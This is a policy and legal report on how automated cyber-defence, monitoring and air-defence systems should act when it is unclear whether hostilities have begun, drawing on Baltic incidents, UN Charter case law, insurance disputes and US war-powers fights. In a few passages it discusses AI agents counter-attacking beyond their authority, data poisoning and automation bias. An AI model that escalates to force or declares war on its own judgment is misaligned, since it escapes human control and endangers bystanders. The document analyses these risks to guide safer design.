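# How automated systems should act when it is unclear whether hostilities have begun

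## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Automated systems now block intrusions into computer networks, watch sea lanes and airspace for signs of attack, and fire defensive weapons. The rules they follow often change once a conflict exists. Whether one exists can stay unclear for hours, for months or forever, and in the meantime the system has to either act or wait.

Suppose that shortly after midnight one winter, in a country on the Baltic, a program built to erase disks starts running inside a power company that also heats a city. An hour later, a telecoms operator loses an undersea cable. At half past two, radar picks up a drone of unknown origin crossing the border. No government has made a statement, and nobody has claimed responsibility, accused anyone or declared a change in the state of alert.

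The night is invented, but it is based on real events. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that on 29 December 2025, during snow and severe cold, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. Two days later, something damaged two cables between Finland and Estonia, and Finland seized the cargo ship *Fitburg*, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). The drone is based on an incident in Latvia. Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 a drone briefly crossed the country's eastern border, fighter jets took off, and the army launched an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site. The army did not say where the intruding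 drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed.

### What each system has to decide

Three automated systems are operating that night. The power company runs a cyber-defence agent. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, without step-by-step direction. A government office runs a monitoring agent that reads cable faults, ship positions and radar tracks and raises alarms. The third system is an air-defence weapon near the border that can fire without a human decision at that moment.

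The cyber-defence agent can stop the disk-erasing program, cut the plant off from outside networks, or strike back at the machine the attack is coming from. At the large Polish plant, security software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour detected the program and blocked it. That was the right move whether or not Poland was at war, but the same can't be said of striking back. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, wrote that most cyber defences they knew of only protected themselves, by raising firewalls or disconnecting, but that states could well program a counter-attack to disable the attacking systems. In the Polish case the attackers worked through hijacked servers and routers, so a counter-attack might well have hit a bystander's equipment.

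The monitoring agent only decides what to report, to whom and how strongly. After the cable faults in the Gulf of Finland, the coast guard first identified three ships and took hours to focus on one, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident*. An alarm in the first hour could reasonably have named all three ships or none. The agent also has to decide whether to report the malware, the cable and the drone in one message. It can describe the same inputs as "three incidents" or "a coordinated attack", and an official who reads the second phrase will probably respond differently.

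The air-defence weapon has minutes at most to choose whether to fire, keep tracking or hold. This choice is hard even for human commanders. Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Poland's military authorised the shootdown of a Russian drone, then held fire as it turned east. Two weeks earlier, NATO jets over Lithuania had tried twice to shoot down another drone and missed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). The head of Lithuania's crisis centre, cited in Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026), thought that bad weather or worry about firing over the area could have contributed. Good reasons to hold fire may be unrelated to whether a war has begun.

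### Three things that can be unclear

People who call such a night ambiguous may mean that they do not know what happened, do not know who did it and why, or cannot agree whether it counts as the start of hostilities. Each of these problems can occur without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

It can take a long time to establish what happened in an attack. The attackers in Poland reset the network devices at the wind and solar farms to factory settings, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack in the same campaign, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. Investigators took over three months to work out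 how the attackers had got in, and the public did not learn of the attack for more than seven months. Anyone who judged the scale of the campaign from public information in January did so without knowing about this plant.

Attribution means deciding who carried out an act, why, and whether a state is responsible. CERT Polska matched the attackers' infrastructure to a group that analysts link to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security firms ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). With cables, the hard part is usually establishing intent. In November 2026, ten months after the event, a Helsinki court found that the *Fitburg*'s captain and a crew member had acted intentionally when the ship dragged its anchor gear along the seabed for about 130 kilometres. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal. As reported,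 the court did not name any state that ordered the act. Swedish prosecutors linked another broken cable to the anchor of the *Vezhen*, but ruled out serious sabotage and blamed a mix of weather, equipment and seamanship, according to Savenko (2026) in *Приговор по делу Fitburg*, an article on the Fitburg verdict for a Russian trade site. Drones are also hard to attribute, since an intruder may belong to a friendly country. The Jerusalem Post's *NATO jets activated following airspace threat over Latvia* reports that Ukrainian military drones have been straying into neighbouring countries.

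More data, such as better logs, ship tracks, wreckage and intercepted messages, helps narrow down what could have happened and who could have done it, but it often comes too late for the system that had to act.

Even if every fact were known, including a recording of a foreign official giving the orders, governments and lawyers could still disagree about whether the night counts as the start of hostilities. They could disagree about whether erasing a company's computers amounts to force if nobody is hurt and the heating stays on, whether an attempt counts if software stopped it, and whether several small acts can add up to one large one. Better sensors cannot settle these disagreements, because they are about which rule to apply. CERT Polska compared the Polish attacks to arson, which is a crime, and Finland took the cable case to a criminal court, but sensor readings did not determine either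 choice.

If an identified army shells a city, few people will dispute that hostilities have begun, so the facts largely settle the question in extreme cases. The incidents on the Baltic fall between the extremes, where the rules are disputed. If a designer used a single score for "the probability that hostilities have begun", it would mix uncertainty about the facts with disagreement about the definition, and nobody reading it could tell how much of each it reflected. Someone with the authority to choose the definition therefore has to do so before such an incident occurs.

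### The law and the orders

Two bodies of international law bear on that choice. The law on going to war (*jus ad bellum*) governs whether a state may use force against another. Its main source is the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force but allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. As Deeks and colleagues note, self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Most states hold that an "armed attack" is graver than a "use of force", so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

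The law on conduct in war (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law) governs how the parties fight, including whom they may target, what precautions they must take to protect civilians, and how they must treat prisoners. It applies once an armed conflict exists in fact, whether or not anyone has declared war. Since the two bodies of law use different tests, an incident can meet one test and fail the other. "Hostilities" in the everyday sense of fighting between organised parties does not reliably match either test. Where no armed conflict exists, peacetime law continues to apply, including the criminal law under which the *Fitburg*'s captain stood trial.

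Soldiers mostly work from rules of engagement, which are orders that set when, where and how they may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law, and commanders can change them overnight. Many permit self-defence against either a hostile act, meaning an attack already under way, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. A unit can face either in peacetime, so its commander does not have to decide that a war has begun before defending it.

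Hostile intent is the harder of the two to automate because it must be inferred from behaviour. A drone that has crossed a border has broken a rule but has not yet attacked anything. Its course, height, speed and likely load are evidence of what it will do next, and the inference can change in a minute. For example, when the drone over Poland turned east, its new course made an attack on Poland less likely, whatever had justified the order to shoot.

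The power company's agent has no rules of engagement because it belongs to a civilian firm. Its authority comes from the firm's rights over its own network and from national law, which in most countries makes it an offence to break into someone else's computers. Two machines a few kilometres apart can therefore have quite different permissions on the same night.

### The gray zone

Officials call the territory between ordinary rivalry and open war the gray zone. In this report, the term means hostile state activity kept below the level that would bring a military response. Congress passed a similar definition in 2022, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. It covers activity that "falls between ordinary statecraft and open warfare" and aims to advance a state's interests as far as possible "without provoking a kinetic military response by the United States".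 The National Intelligence Council's *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024) defines the gray zone slightly differently, as below armed conflict but outside historically legitimate statecraft, and forecasts that such acts will become more frequent and more damaging through 2030.

Neither the lower nor the upper edge of the gray zone is sharp. Popp and Canna (2016), in *The Characterization and Conditions of the Gray Zone*, put a draft definition from a US military study team to four specialists. Michael Mazarr would have changed nothing. Hal Brands found the lower edge vague, since ordinary statecraft also uses coercion. The draft set the upper edge at large-scale military conflict, but Christopher Paul thought aggressors try to stay below a lower threshold, the level at which the victim retaliates in proportion to its losses. Paul and Erik Gartzke both doubted that ambiguity is essential, and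 Paul asked whether a state might act openly and still be in the gray zone.

Paul's version of the upper edge, which depends on the victim's likely response, seems more useful for anyone setting up an automated defence, but that edge moves whenever the victim changes its rules, including the rules inside its machines. No instrument can detect that an act is "gray zone", because the label describes what the attacker intends and what the defender will tolerate, so it makes a poor trigger. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) states that its terms do not supersede any US legal definitions. If a rule tells a system to behave differently "in the gray zone", the system has to determine which acts count, which its owners have not decided.

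### Systems that act and systems that advise

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways AI could enter a state's decision to resort to force. In automated self-defence, the system works out a course of action and carries it out, so in some settings the state has in effect let a machine start an armed conflict. Their examples are automated responses to cyber attacks and encounters between uncrewed vehicles that escalate unintentionally. Decision-support systems supply predictions or recommendations, but humans make the final decision. They argue that international regulation has concentrated on AI weapons used in the conduct of war and mostly overlooked both uses of AI in deciding whether to go to war. They think more direct use of AI in these decisions is inevitable, but grant that the proposal is still speculative.

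The air-defence weapon on the Baltic night is an example of automated self-defence, and the monitoring agent is an example of decision support. How to classify the cyber-defence agent depends on what it does. Blocking a program on its owner's own computers is self-defence only in the loose sense, and no state would treat it as a resort to force. Disabling a server abroad might count as a resort to force if the effects were serious enough.

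The line is also less clear when one system's output affects what another may do. Suppose the monitoring agent reports a coordinated attack and a duty officer raises the posture, the declared state (peace, heightened alert, conflict) that fixes what each system may do. The weapon at the border may now fire on tracks it would not have fired on an hour earlier. The officer made the decision, but relied on the agent's description of events as a coordinated attack. Erskine and Miller doubt that a human arbiter is always much of a check, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow computer output.

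### Two ways to fail

A false alarm occurs when a system responds to an attack that isn't happening, and so acts as if at war when the country is at peace. A weapon might shoot at a friendly state's stray drone and the debris might fall on a village, or a cyber agent might wreck a hijacked server whose owner was not involved. Bad luck can cause such errors, but a brief by Ashley Deeks in Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, also lists poor training, data poisoning by another state, and unintended interactions between two AI-driven systems.

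A system can also act as if at peace when the country is under attack, which is called a miss. At the large Polish plant, there were suspicious signs between March and July 2025, including the theft of the plant's entire directory of accounts. The disk-erasing program followed in December. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both, and a defender who had seen only the earlier signs could reasonably have taken them for spying. At the smaller plant, the attackers stopped the turbine, and only the operators' quick reaction kept the outage short.

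Deeks and colleagues suggest that a state deciding whether to strike first should estimate the damage it may suffer by waiting, the damage it may do by acting needlessly, and the damage its enemy would then inflict in return. The risk of retaliation sets this problem apart from medical screening, where officials routinely count false positives and false negatives. If an automated system wrongly detects the start of a conflict and shoots down another state's aircraft, that state may retaliate, and the error will have started a real conflict.

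Given the same evidence, a setting that makes one of these failures rarer usually makes the other more common. The right balance between them depends on the response. Wrongly blocking a program at the power company interrupts a task that an engineer can restart in the morning, but a missile strike can't be undone.

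## Finding which threshold applies and who may declare it crossed

A defence ministry, an international court, a parliament and an insurance company might all have to decide whether the events of the Baltic night amounted to war. They would use different tests and could reach different answers from the same facts. One test depends on how much damage an attack does, another on whether two states' forces have clashed at all, and a third on whether fighting with an armed group has gone on long enough. A minister may decide in minutes, while a court can take fifteen years.

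### Force and armed attack under the UN Charter

The Charter defines neither "use of force", which Article 2(4) prohibits, nor "armed attack", against which Article 51 permits self-defence. The leading interpretation is the 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* by the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. Nicaragua had complained that the United States was arming rebels against it and mining its harbours. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels Nicaragua had supplied with weapons.

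The Court distinguished armed attacks, the gravest forms of force, from less grave forms. A state that sends armed bands over a border commits an armed attack when the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one if regular troops had carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack. Giving rebels weapons is not one either, although it may still be an unlawful use of force. The US argument failed because whatever Nicaragua had done for El Salvador's rebels was not an armed attack.

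The judges gave no figure for how large an armed attack must be. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about US strikes on Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could qualify. It also considered a series of earlier incidents together and did not find that they amounted to an armed attack. This suggests that small attacks can in principle add up to an armed attack, but a defender has to guess at the total required.

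The United States has long rejected the gap between a use of force and an armed attack, holding that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any unlawful use of force. Two allies with identical interceptors and radar tracks could therefore disagree about whether either may lawfully fire back. The next section covers what a state may do in response to something less than an armed attack.

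The victim state applies the test first, for itself, and must immediately report what it does in self-defence to the UN Security Council. The Council can step in, but any of its five permanent members can block it. The International Court of Justice rules last, if at all, and it decided *Oil Platforms* fifteen years after the last strike. If the victim is a NATO member, the alliance's mutual defence clause, Article 5, also depends on an "armed attack", and the allies act by consensus. In 2014 they agreed that a cyberattack could qualify, and in 2021 that a series of smaller ones might. After Iranian hackers disabled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania's prime minister considered invoking Article 5, then cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. He made a political choice about what to call the same set of facts.

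### When an armed conflict begins and ends

The law on conduct in war has its own threshold. Common Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies them to declared war and "any other armed conflict" between states, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war. No official body is responsible for certifying that a conflict exists. Commanders and government lawyers judge the facts as events unfold, and courts may judge them again years later.

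Lawyers disagree about whether a first shot is enough to start an armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Conventions, wrote in its 1952 commentary that any difference between two states that leads armed forces to intervene is an armed conflict, however short or bloodless. It kept that view in its 2016 revision. The US Defense Department's law of war manual similarly treats hostile action between two states' forces as sufficient, whatever its duration or intensity. The reason is that a pilot captured in the first minute needs the protection due to a prisoner of war at that moment, and would not have it under a rule that applied only once the fighting had grown.

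On the other side, a committee of the International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, surveyed state practice and concluded in 2010 that every armed conflict involves fighting of some intensity. Governments often treat a border shooting or a clash between patrol boats as an "incident" and continue to apply peacetime law. Critics of the first-shot view also worry that a low threshold makes the permission to kill apply earlier, along with the protections. Once an armed conflict exists, a soldier may attack enemy soldiers without waiting for them to threaten anyone.

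This dispute matters less for an automated system than for a court, because a designer can separate precautions for civilians from permission to select targets by status. The precautions can apply from the first shot, or before it, and they do little harm if the shot turns out to be an isolated incident. The permission can be withheld until a named official grants it. If one "armed conflict" flag controls both, the system will either protect civilians too late or start killing people for their status too early.

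The 2016 commentary also makes an exception for mistakes, under which a shot fired at a foreign aircraft in error does not by itself start an armed conflict if the government that controls the weapon does not endorse the act. But the aircraft's owner has to believe the explanation, and may have an automated defence of its own. A later section covers whether the government must answer for the error.

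Fighting between a state and an armed group, or between armed groups, must meet a stricter test than fighting between states to count as an armed conflict. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes against detainees, argued that there had been no armed conflict where the alleged crimes took place. In 1995 the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia responded with the definition that lawyers still use. They held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" involving organised armed groups. The tribunal later reduced the second part to two requirements, the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the parties. Signs of intensity include the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of civilians who fled. Signs of organisation include a chain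 of command, a headquarters, and the ability to plan operations and negotiate as a single party.

"Protracted" can cover brief fighting. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that a battle of about thirty hours at an Argentine army barracks in 1989 was enough. Many events that attract wide attention fall well short of the threshold. When a ransomware gang crippled Costa Rican ministries in 2022, the president said that the country was at war, but he legally declared a national emergency. A monitoring agent that relied on his statement would have switched to the wrong rules.

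The end of a conflict is harder to identify than its start. According to the *Tadić* judges, the law of war continues to apply after the shooting stops, until the parties reach a general conclusion of peace or, in a conflict inside one state, a peaceful settlement. Under the Geneva Conventions, different rules end at different times. A state must release prisoners of war when "active hostilities" cease, while many of the rules that protect civilians apply until the general close of military operations. A ceasefire may therefore trigger the duty to release prisoners while those civilian protections remain in force.

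### Cyber operations that break nothing

All of these rules were developed with shelling and border crossings in mind. The fullest attempt to apply them to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Government lawyers use it as a starting point even when they disagree with it, though it is not a treaty and binds no one.

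Following *Nicaragua*, the experts treated a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify as one. They listed factors that states are likely to weigh. Severity is the most important, and the others include how quickly and directly the harm follows, how far the operation intrudes, whether its effects can be measured, and how closely a military or government is involved. The experts agreed that an operation that kills or seriously injures people, or does significant physical damage, could be an armed attack. They disagreed about operations that cause no injury or physical damage, such as one that crashes a stock exchange. Some thought this was only financial loss and therefore not an armed attack, while others thought the results were catastrophic enough to qualify.

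The experts disagreed even when a cyber operation caused physical damage. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual records that they all considered Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, a use of force. Only some considered it an armed attack, and the group was divided over whether it had started an international armed conflict.

Governments have since published their own positions, which differ most on the questions defenders need answered. France wrote in 2019 that an operation without physical effects can be a use of force, depending on its origin, its target and its actual or intended effects. It also wrote that a cyberattack could reach the level of an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage or paralysed large parts of the country's activity. The Netherlands said the same year that it could not rule out treating a very serious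 financial or economic impact as force. Norway gave the example of digital sabotage against a state's banking system. The United States has concentrated on death, injury and significant destruction, with examples such as a nuclear meltdown or an opened dam. Poland's 2022 statement listed permanent and significant damage to a power plant among its examples. By that wording, the attack on the large Polish plant would not count, because security software blocked the disk-erasing program. The stopped turbine at the smaller plant probably would not count either, because operators got the plant running again.

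Cyber operations alone can in principle start an armed conflict between states, according to the Tallinn experts and France. It is harder to say when an operation counts as "armed". The Red Cross commentary treats a destructive cyber operation much like a bombing, but leaves open whether one that only disables computers would count. The threshold for conflicts with armed groups is so high that the Tallinn experts expected cyber operations alone to meet it only in exceptional cases. Hackers who know each other only online will also rarely have the command structure that *Tadić* requires.

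Even after a conflict has begun, states and legal experts also disagree about whether disabling a computer is an "attack", the term that triggers many precautions in the law of war. France counts an operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that an operation counts only if it is expected to cause physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts would count a loss of function if repairing it required replacing physical parts. A cyber-defence agent that shuts down a foreign server for an hour would therefore have carried out an attack under France's definition but not under Israel's.

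### War exclusions in insurance

A private company is more likely to come across the word "war" in its insurance policy than in a treaty. In June 2017 attackers hid malware, which became known as NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug maker Merck, which put its losses at around $1.4 billion. The United States, Britain and other governments blamed Russia's military.

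Merck's property policies covered the destruction of data but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers argued that "hostile", in its ordinary meaning, covers any government action intended to do harm, whether or not soldiers are involved. Merck replied that exclusions like this one had long been written for armed conflict, and that the insurers could have named cyberattacks if they had wanted to exclude them.

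A New Jersey trial court agreed with Merck, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting firm's software, even if a government was behind it. They therefore did not need to decide who had written NotPetya. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case, so the ruling is persuasive elsewhere but not definitive.

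From March 2023, the Lloyd's of London market required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. Under some of its model clauses, the main evidence of who carried out an attack is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has blamed another state. Until that government makes a statement, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. These clauses are more specific than most military doctrine because they identify both the test and the body whose statement counts. They also give a company a reason to check how its software describes attacks, because if a cyber-defence agent writes "attack by a foreign state" in an incident log on thin evidence, the insurer's lawyers may later quote it.

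### "Hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution

In American law, the term "hostilities" is tied to a deadline. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from waging war on their own authority. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where imminent involvement in them is clearly indicated, must report to Congress within 48 hours. Sixty days after the report is due, he must end the operation unless Congress has authorised it. He can extend the deadline by up to 30 days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

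Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, and Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes the two readings that have competed since. The House committee that drafted the law said it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was broader, and that it covered "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. In 1975, the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the executive branch took the word to mean units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces, which requires both sides to be shooting.

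#### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025 the United States began bombing boats that it said were smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. By 2 November it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. The White House had reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities ran out on 3 November. As the date approached, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, reportedly told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities.

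The reasoning, an unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post*, was that the law concerns "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone on the targeted boats to hit back.

The argument has some support in past practice. The 1975 definition requires an exchange of fire, and there is no exchange if a crew cannot shoot back. In 2011 the Obama administration used a related theory to keep bombing Libya past the deadline, against the advice of its own Office of Legal Counsel. It relied on a combination of four limits: on the mission, the danger to US forces, the risk of escalation and the means used. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected that theory with votes from both parties. The reported case for the boat strikes goes further, because it rests almost entirely on the limited danger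 to US forces.

Just Security gives several reasons to reject it. Presidents of both parties had reported strikes from a safe distance as hostilities, including cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Congress wrote the law while Nixon was bombing Cambodia, so it is hard to believe that lawmakers meant to leave out air strikes. The administration's September report fits only the "hostilities" category, since no troops had entered a foreign country, but by November the administration held that strikes of the same kind no longer qualified. The government was also claiming to be in a non-international armed conflict with the smugglers. If hostilities is the broader term, as the House committee said, a country cannot be in an armed conflict without being in hostilities.

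The critics have the better reading of the history, since the official's account does not fit the House committee's explanation. The official's account also has an odd consequence for automated weapons. If the test is danger to a country's own personnel, replacing crews with machines means fewer operations count as hostilities, even though the people being bombed face the same harm. A force with no one aboard could strike for years without triggering the time limit.

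#### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported the strikes to Congress on 2 March (Manes, 2026, *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*), and that report set the deadline at 1 May. On 7 April he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. On 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian oil exports, and on 19 April a destroyer disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire before Marines seized it.

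On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, calls the underlying theory "intermittent hostilities", under which the clock stops when the fighting stops and a new clock starts if fighting resumes. The Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate events, and the Biden administration did the same with air strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. Three days after the letter, the Navy began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Officials presented this as a separate, defensive mission in which US forces would fire only if fired on first.

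Critics disputed both the definition and the facts. A blockade works by threatening force, and US courts and government lawyers have long regarded it as an act of war. The *Letter to OLC* (2026) from Senator Kelly's office argued that the blockade and the continued use of lethal force were both hostilities. Anderson's narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that the law also covers imminent hostilities, so a lack of firing would not be enough, and Trump was threatening to resume the war at any moment. The firing had not stopped either. On 4 May US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats, and the next day the top US general said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. He described all of it as below the threshold of "major combat operations", a different test that is not in the statute.

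The administration's reporting was also inconsistent. Earlier presidents who treated episodes as separate filed a report after each one. As of early May, Anderson found no public report for the blockade, the seizure or the escort mission, which suggests that the administration saw them as parts of one conflict.

In June both chambers of Congress directed the president to withdraw from hostilities with Iran, the first time they had done so by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The Senate voted 50 to 48 (DeCamp, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The resolution's legal force is doubtful because the Supreme Court ruled in a 1983 case on another subject that Congress cannot bind the executive in this way. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) argues that the resolution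 still matters because a president who acts against the express will of Congress has the weakest claim to authority.

The two countries had signed a memorandum on 17 June, but in a letter dated 10 July, Trump told Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July, after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Zengerle (2026), in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, reports that the Trump administration saw this as opening a new 60-day window. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, objects in *The War Clock Never Stopped* that the administration had not treated the months of relative calm between June 2025 and February 2026 as an end to hostilities, so a few days in June could hardly count as one. POGO counts nine days between the memorandum and renewed strikes, which would put the first of those strikes in late June, before the 7 July date given in Trump's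 letter.

The second window, counted from that letter, closed in early September. Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that US forces struck Iranian air defences again in November. On 19 November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a House-passed resolution to end the war or require approval for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. In early December the blockade was still in force and Trump said he no longer needed an agreement with Iran, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of the votes to override a veto. As of May, courts had dismissed every earlier suit over the 60-day limit without deciding who was right.

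As of December 2026 the war continues, and the president and his critics still disagree about whether it is one war or two. If a US warship's defences had been set to follow the official position, the hostilities setting would have come on in February. The official end date was 7 April, but Trump did not tell Congress this until 1 May. Either way, the setting would have been off on 4 May, when Iranian missiles were in the air. The ship needed its right of self-defence that day under any reading of the statute, which was never meant to govern that right.

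### One cyberattack under every test

The tests give different results even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a foreign military unit erases the disks of 10,000 computers at a power company in a NATO country. Heating fails in one city for six hours. Nobody is hurt, no machinery breaks, and staff restore the computers by reinstalling software. Investigators prove who did it, and the attacking government admits it.

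| Test | Who applies it | Likely answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force, UN Charter | The victim state, perhaps a court later | Disputed: arguable on France's criteria, doubtful if physical damage is necessary | A wrecked turbine |
| Armed attack, UN Charter | The victim state; all the allies, if it asks NATO for help | Probably no | Deaths, or a long national outage |
| Armed conflict between states, Common Article 2 | No single body; governments and courts judge the facts | Disputed, since nothing broke | Physical destruction, or an exchange of fire |
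| Armed conflict with a group, *Tadić* | No single body, as above | No: the attacker is a state | An organised group and sustained violence |
| Hostilities, War Powers Resolution | The president reports; Congress can object | No on the 1975 reading; possible on the 1973 one if US forces there face a clear danger of armed conflict | US forces coming under fire |
| Older war exclusion, as in Merck's policies | The insurer, then a court | No, so the insurer pays | Use of the malware as part of a military operation |
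| Newer exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks | The insurer, then a court | Arguable: it depends on how badly the state's functioning suffered | A longer or wider outage |

If a specification says only "if hostilities begin", whoever reads it next, possibly a programmer or a language model, has to choose among these rows. The specification has to name the test, who applies it, and the form in which their decision reaches the system. For the weapon at the border, that could be an order from the chief of defence stating that an armed conflict exists under Common Article 2. The power company has no authority to make such a finding, so its agent's permissions should depend on events in its own network and, where national law provides for it, on a notice from a named government agency. Those permissions should not change because of a minister's speech, a newspaper headline or the agent's own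 conclusion that the country is at war.

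## Sorting the responses by what they can do to others

A designer can avoid much of the dispute about thresholds by first sorting the possible responses by what they can do to people outside the owner's network. An agent doesn't have to determine whether the Baltic night was an armed conflict before stopping a disk-erasing program on its owner's computers, because the owner is allowed to stop the program either way. But an agent needs a legal basis to break into a server in another country, and which basis is available may depend on whether there was an armed conflict.

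The responses form a rough ladder. Each step up is usually harder to undo and puts more outsiders at risk.

| Response | Can it be undone? | Who else may suffer | Does its legality depend on a conflict existing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and warn | Mostly, though a public accusation is hard to take back | People whose data the system logs; anyone it wrongly names | No |
| Block traffic | Usually within minutes | Customers and partners whose connections fail | No |
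| Isolate one's own machines | Usually, but a turbine or a heating network may take hours to restart | Everyone who relies on the service | No |
| Act on the systems of a consenting third party | An account suspension, yes; deleted data, often not | The third party's other customers | No, if the act stays within the consent |
| Enter or disrupt systems abroad | Sometimes | Owners of hijacked machines and the people they serve | Often: outside an armed conflict, a state may need a special justification |
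| Use physical force | No | Anyone in, under or near the target | Usually: force against another state requires an armed attack under the UN Charter, but a state has more freedom in its own airspace |

The order is only approximate. Cutting a heating plant off from its control room in January could do more harm than an hour's intrusion into a rented server. Physical force doesn't always depend on a conflict, because a state has wide powers over intruders in its own airspace. Latvia launched its interceptor drone, and Poland authorised a shootdown, without claiming to be at war. Those powers are narrower if people may be aboard. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, subject to their rights under the UN Charter. Whoever controls the weapon near the border should therefore ask whether the track could be a crewed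 aircraft before asking whether the country is at war.

### Steps that need no finding of war

Suppose the power company's agent detects the disk-erasing program. It blocks the program, saves a copy of the computer's memory for investigators, disables the stolen accounts, cuts the office network off from the turbine controls, and warns the national computer emergency team. The company's rights over its own equipment and its contracts with staff and customers allow all of this. The agent can take these steps even if no one knows who wrote the program, what they wanted, or whether lawyers would call the attack a use of force.

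The limits on these steps are mostly peacetime limits too. Privacy law restricts what the agent may record, and safety rules restrict which machines it may disconnect. EU rules let internet providers block traffic to protect network security, but only for as long as necessary. A government may change such limits in an emergency, for instance by ordering power companies to stay connected to the grid. The agent then needs a reliable way to receive the order, but it still doesn't need to judge for itself whether a war has begun.

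The same goes for much of what the monitoring agent does. It can tell the grid operator that a power company and an undersea cable failed within an hour of each other, and say nothing about the cause. The operator can bring reserve plants online based on that information alone.

### Machines that belong to someone else

If the attack comes from a rented server, the power company can ask the firm that rents it out to suspend the customer. The firm acts on its own equipment under its own contract, so nobody has to break into the server. If a machine's owner can't be reached, a court order can sometimes replace the owner's consent. In December 2023 the FBI obtained one to remove malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers, which hackers working for China had hijacked to hide their operations. The FBI also blocked the routers from reconnecting to the hackers' network, though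 owners could undo the block by restarting their routers, which left them open to reinfection.

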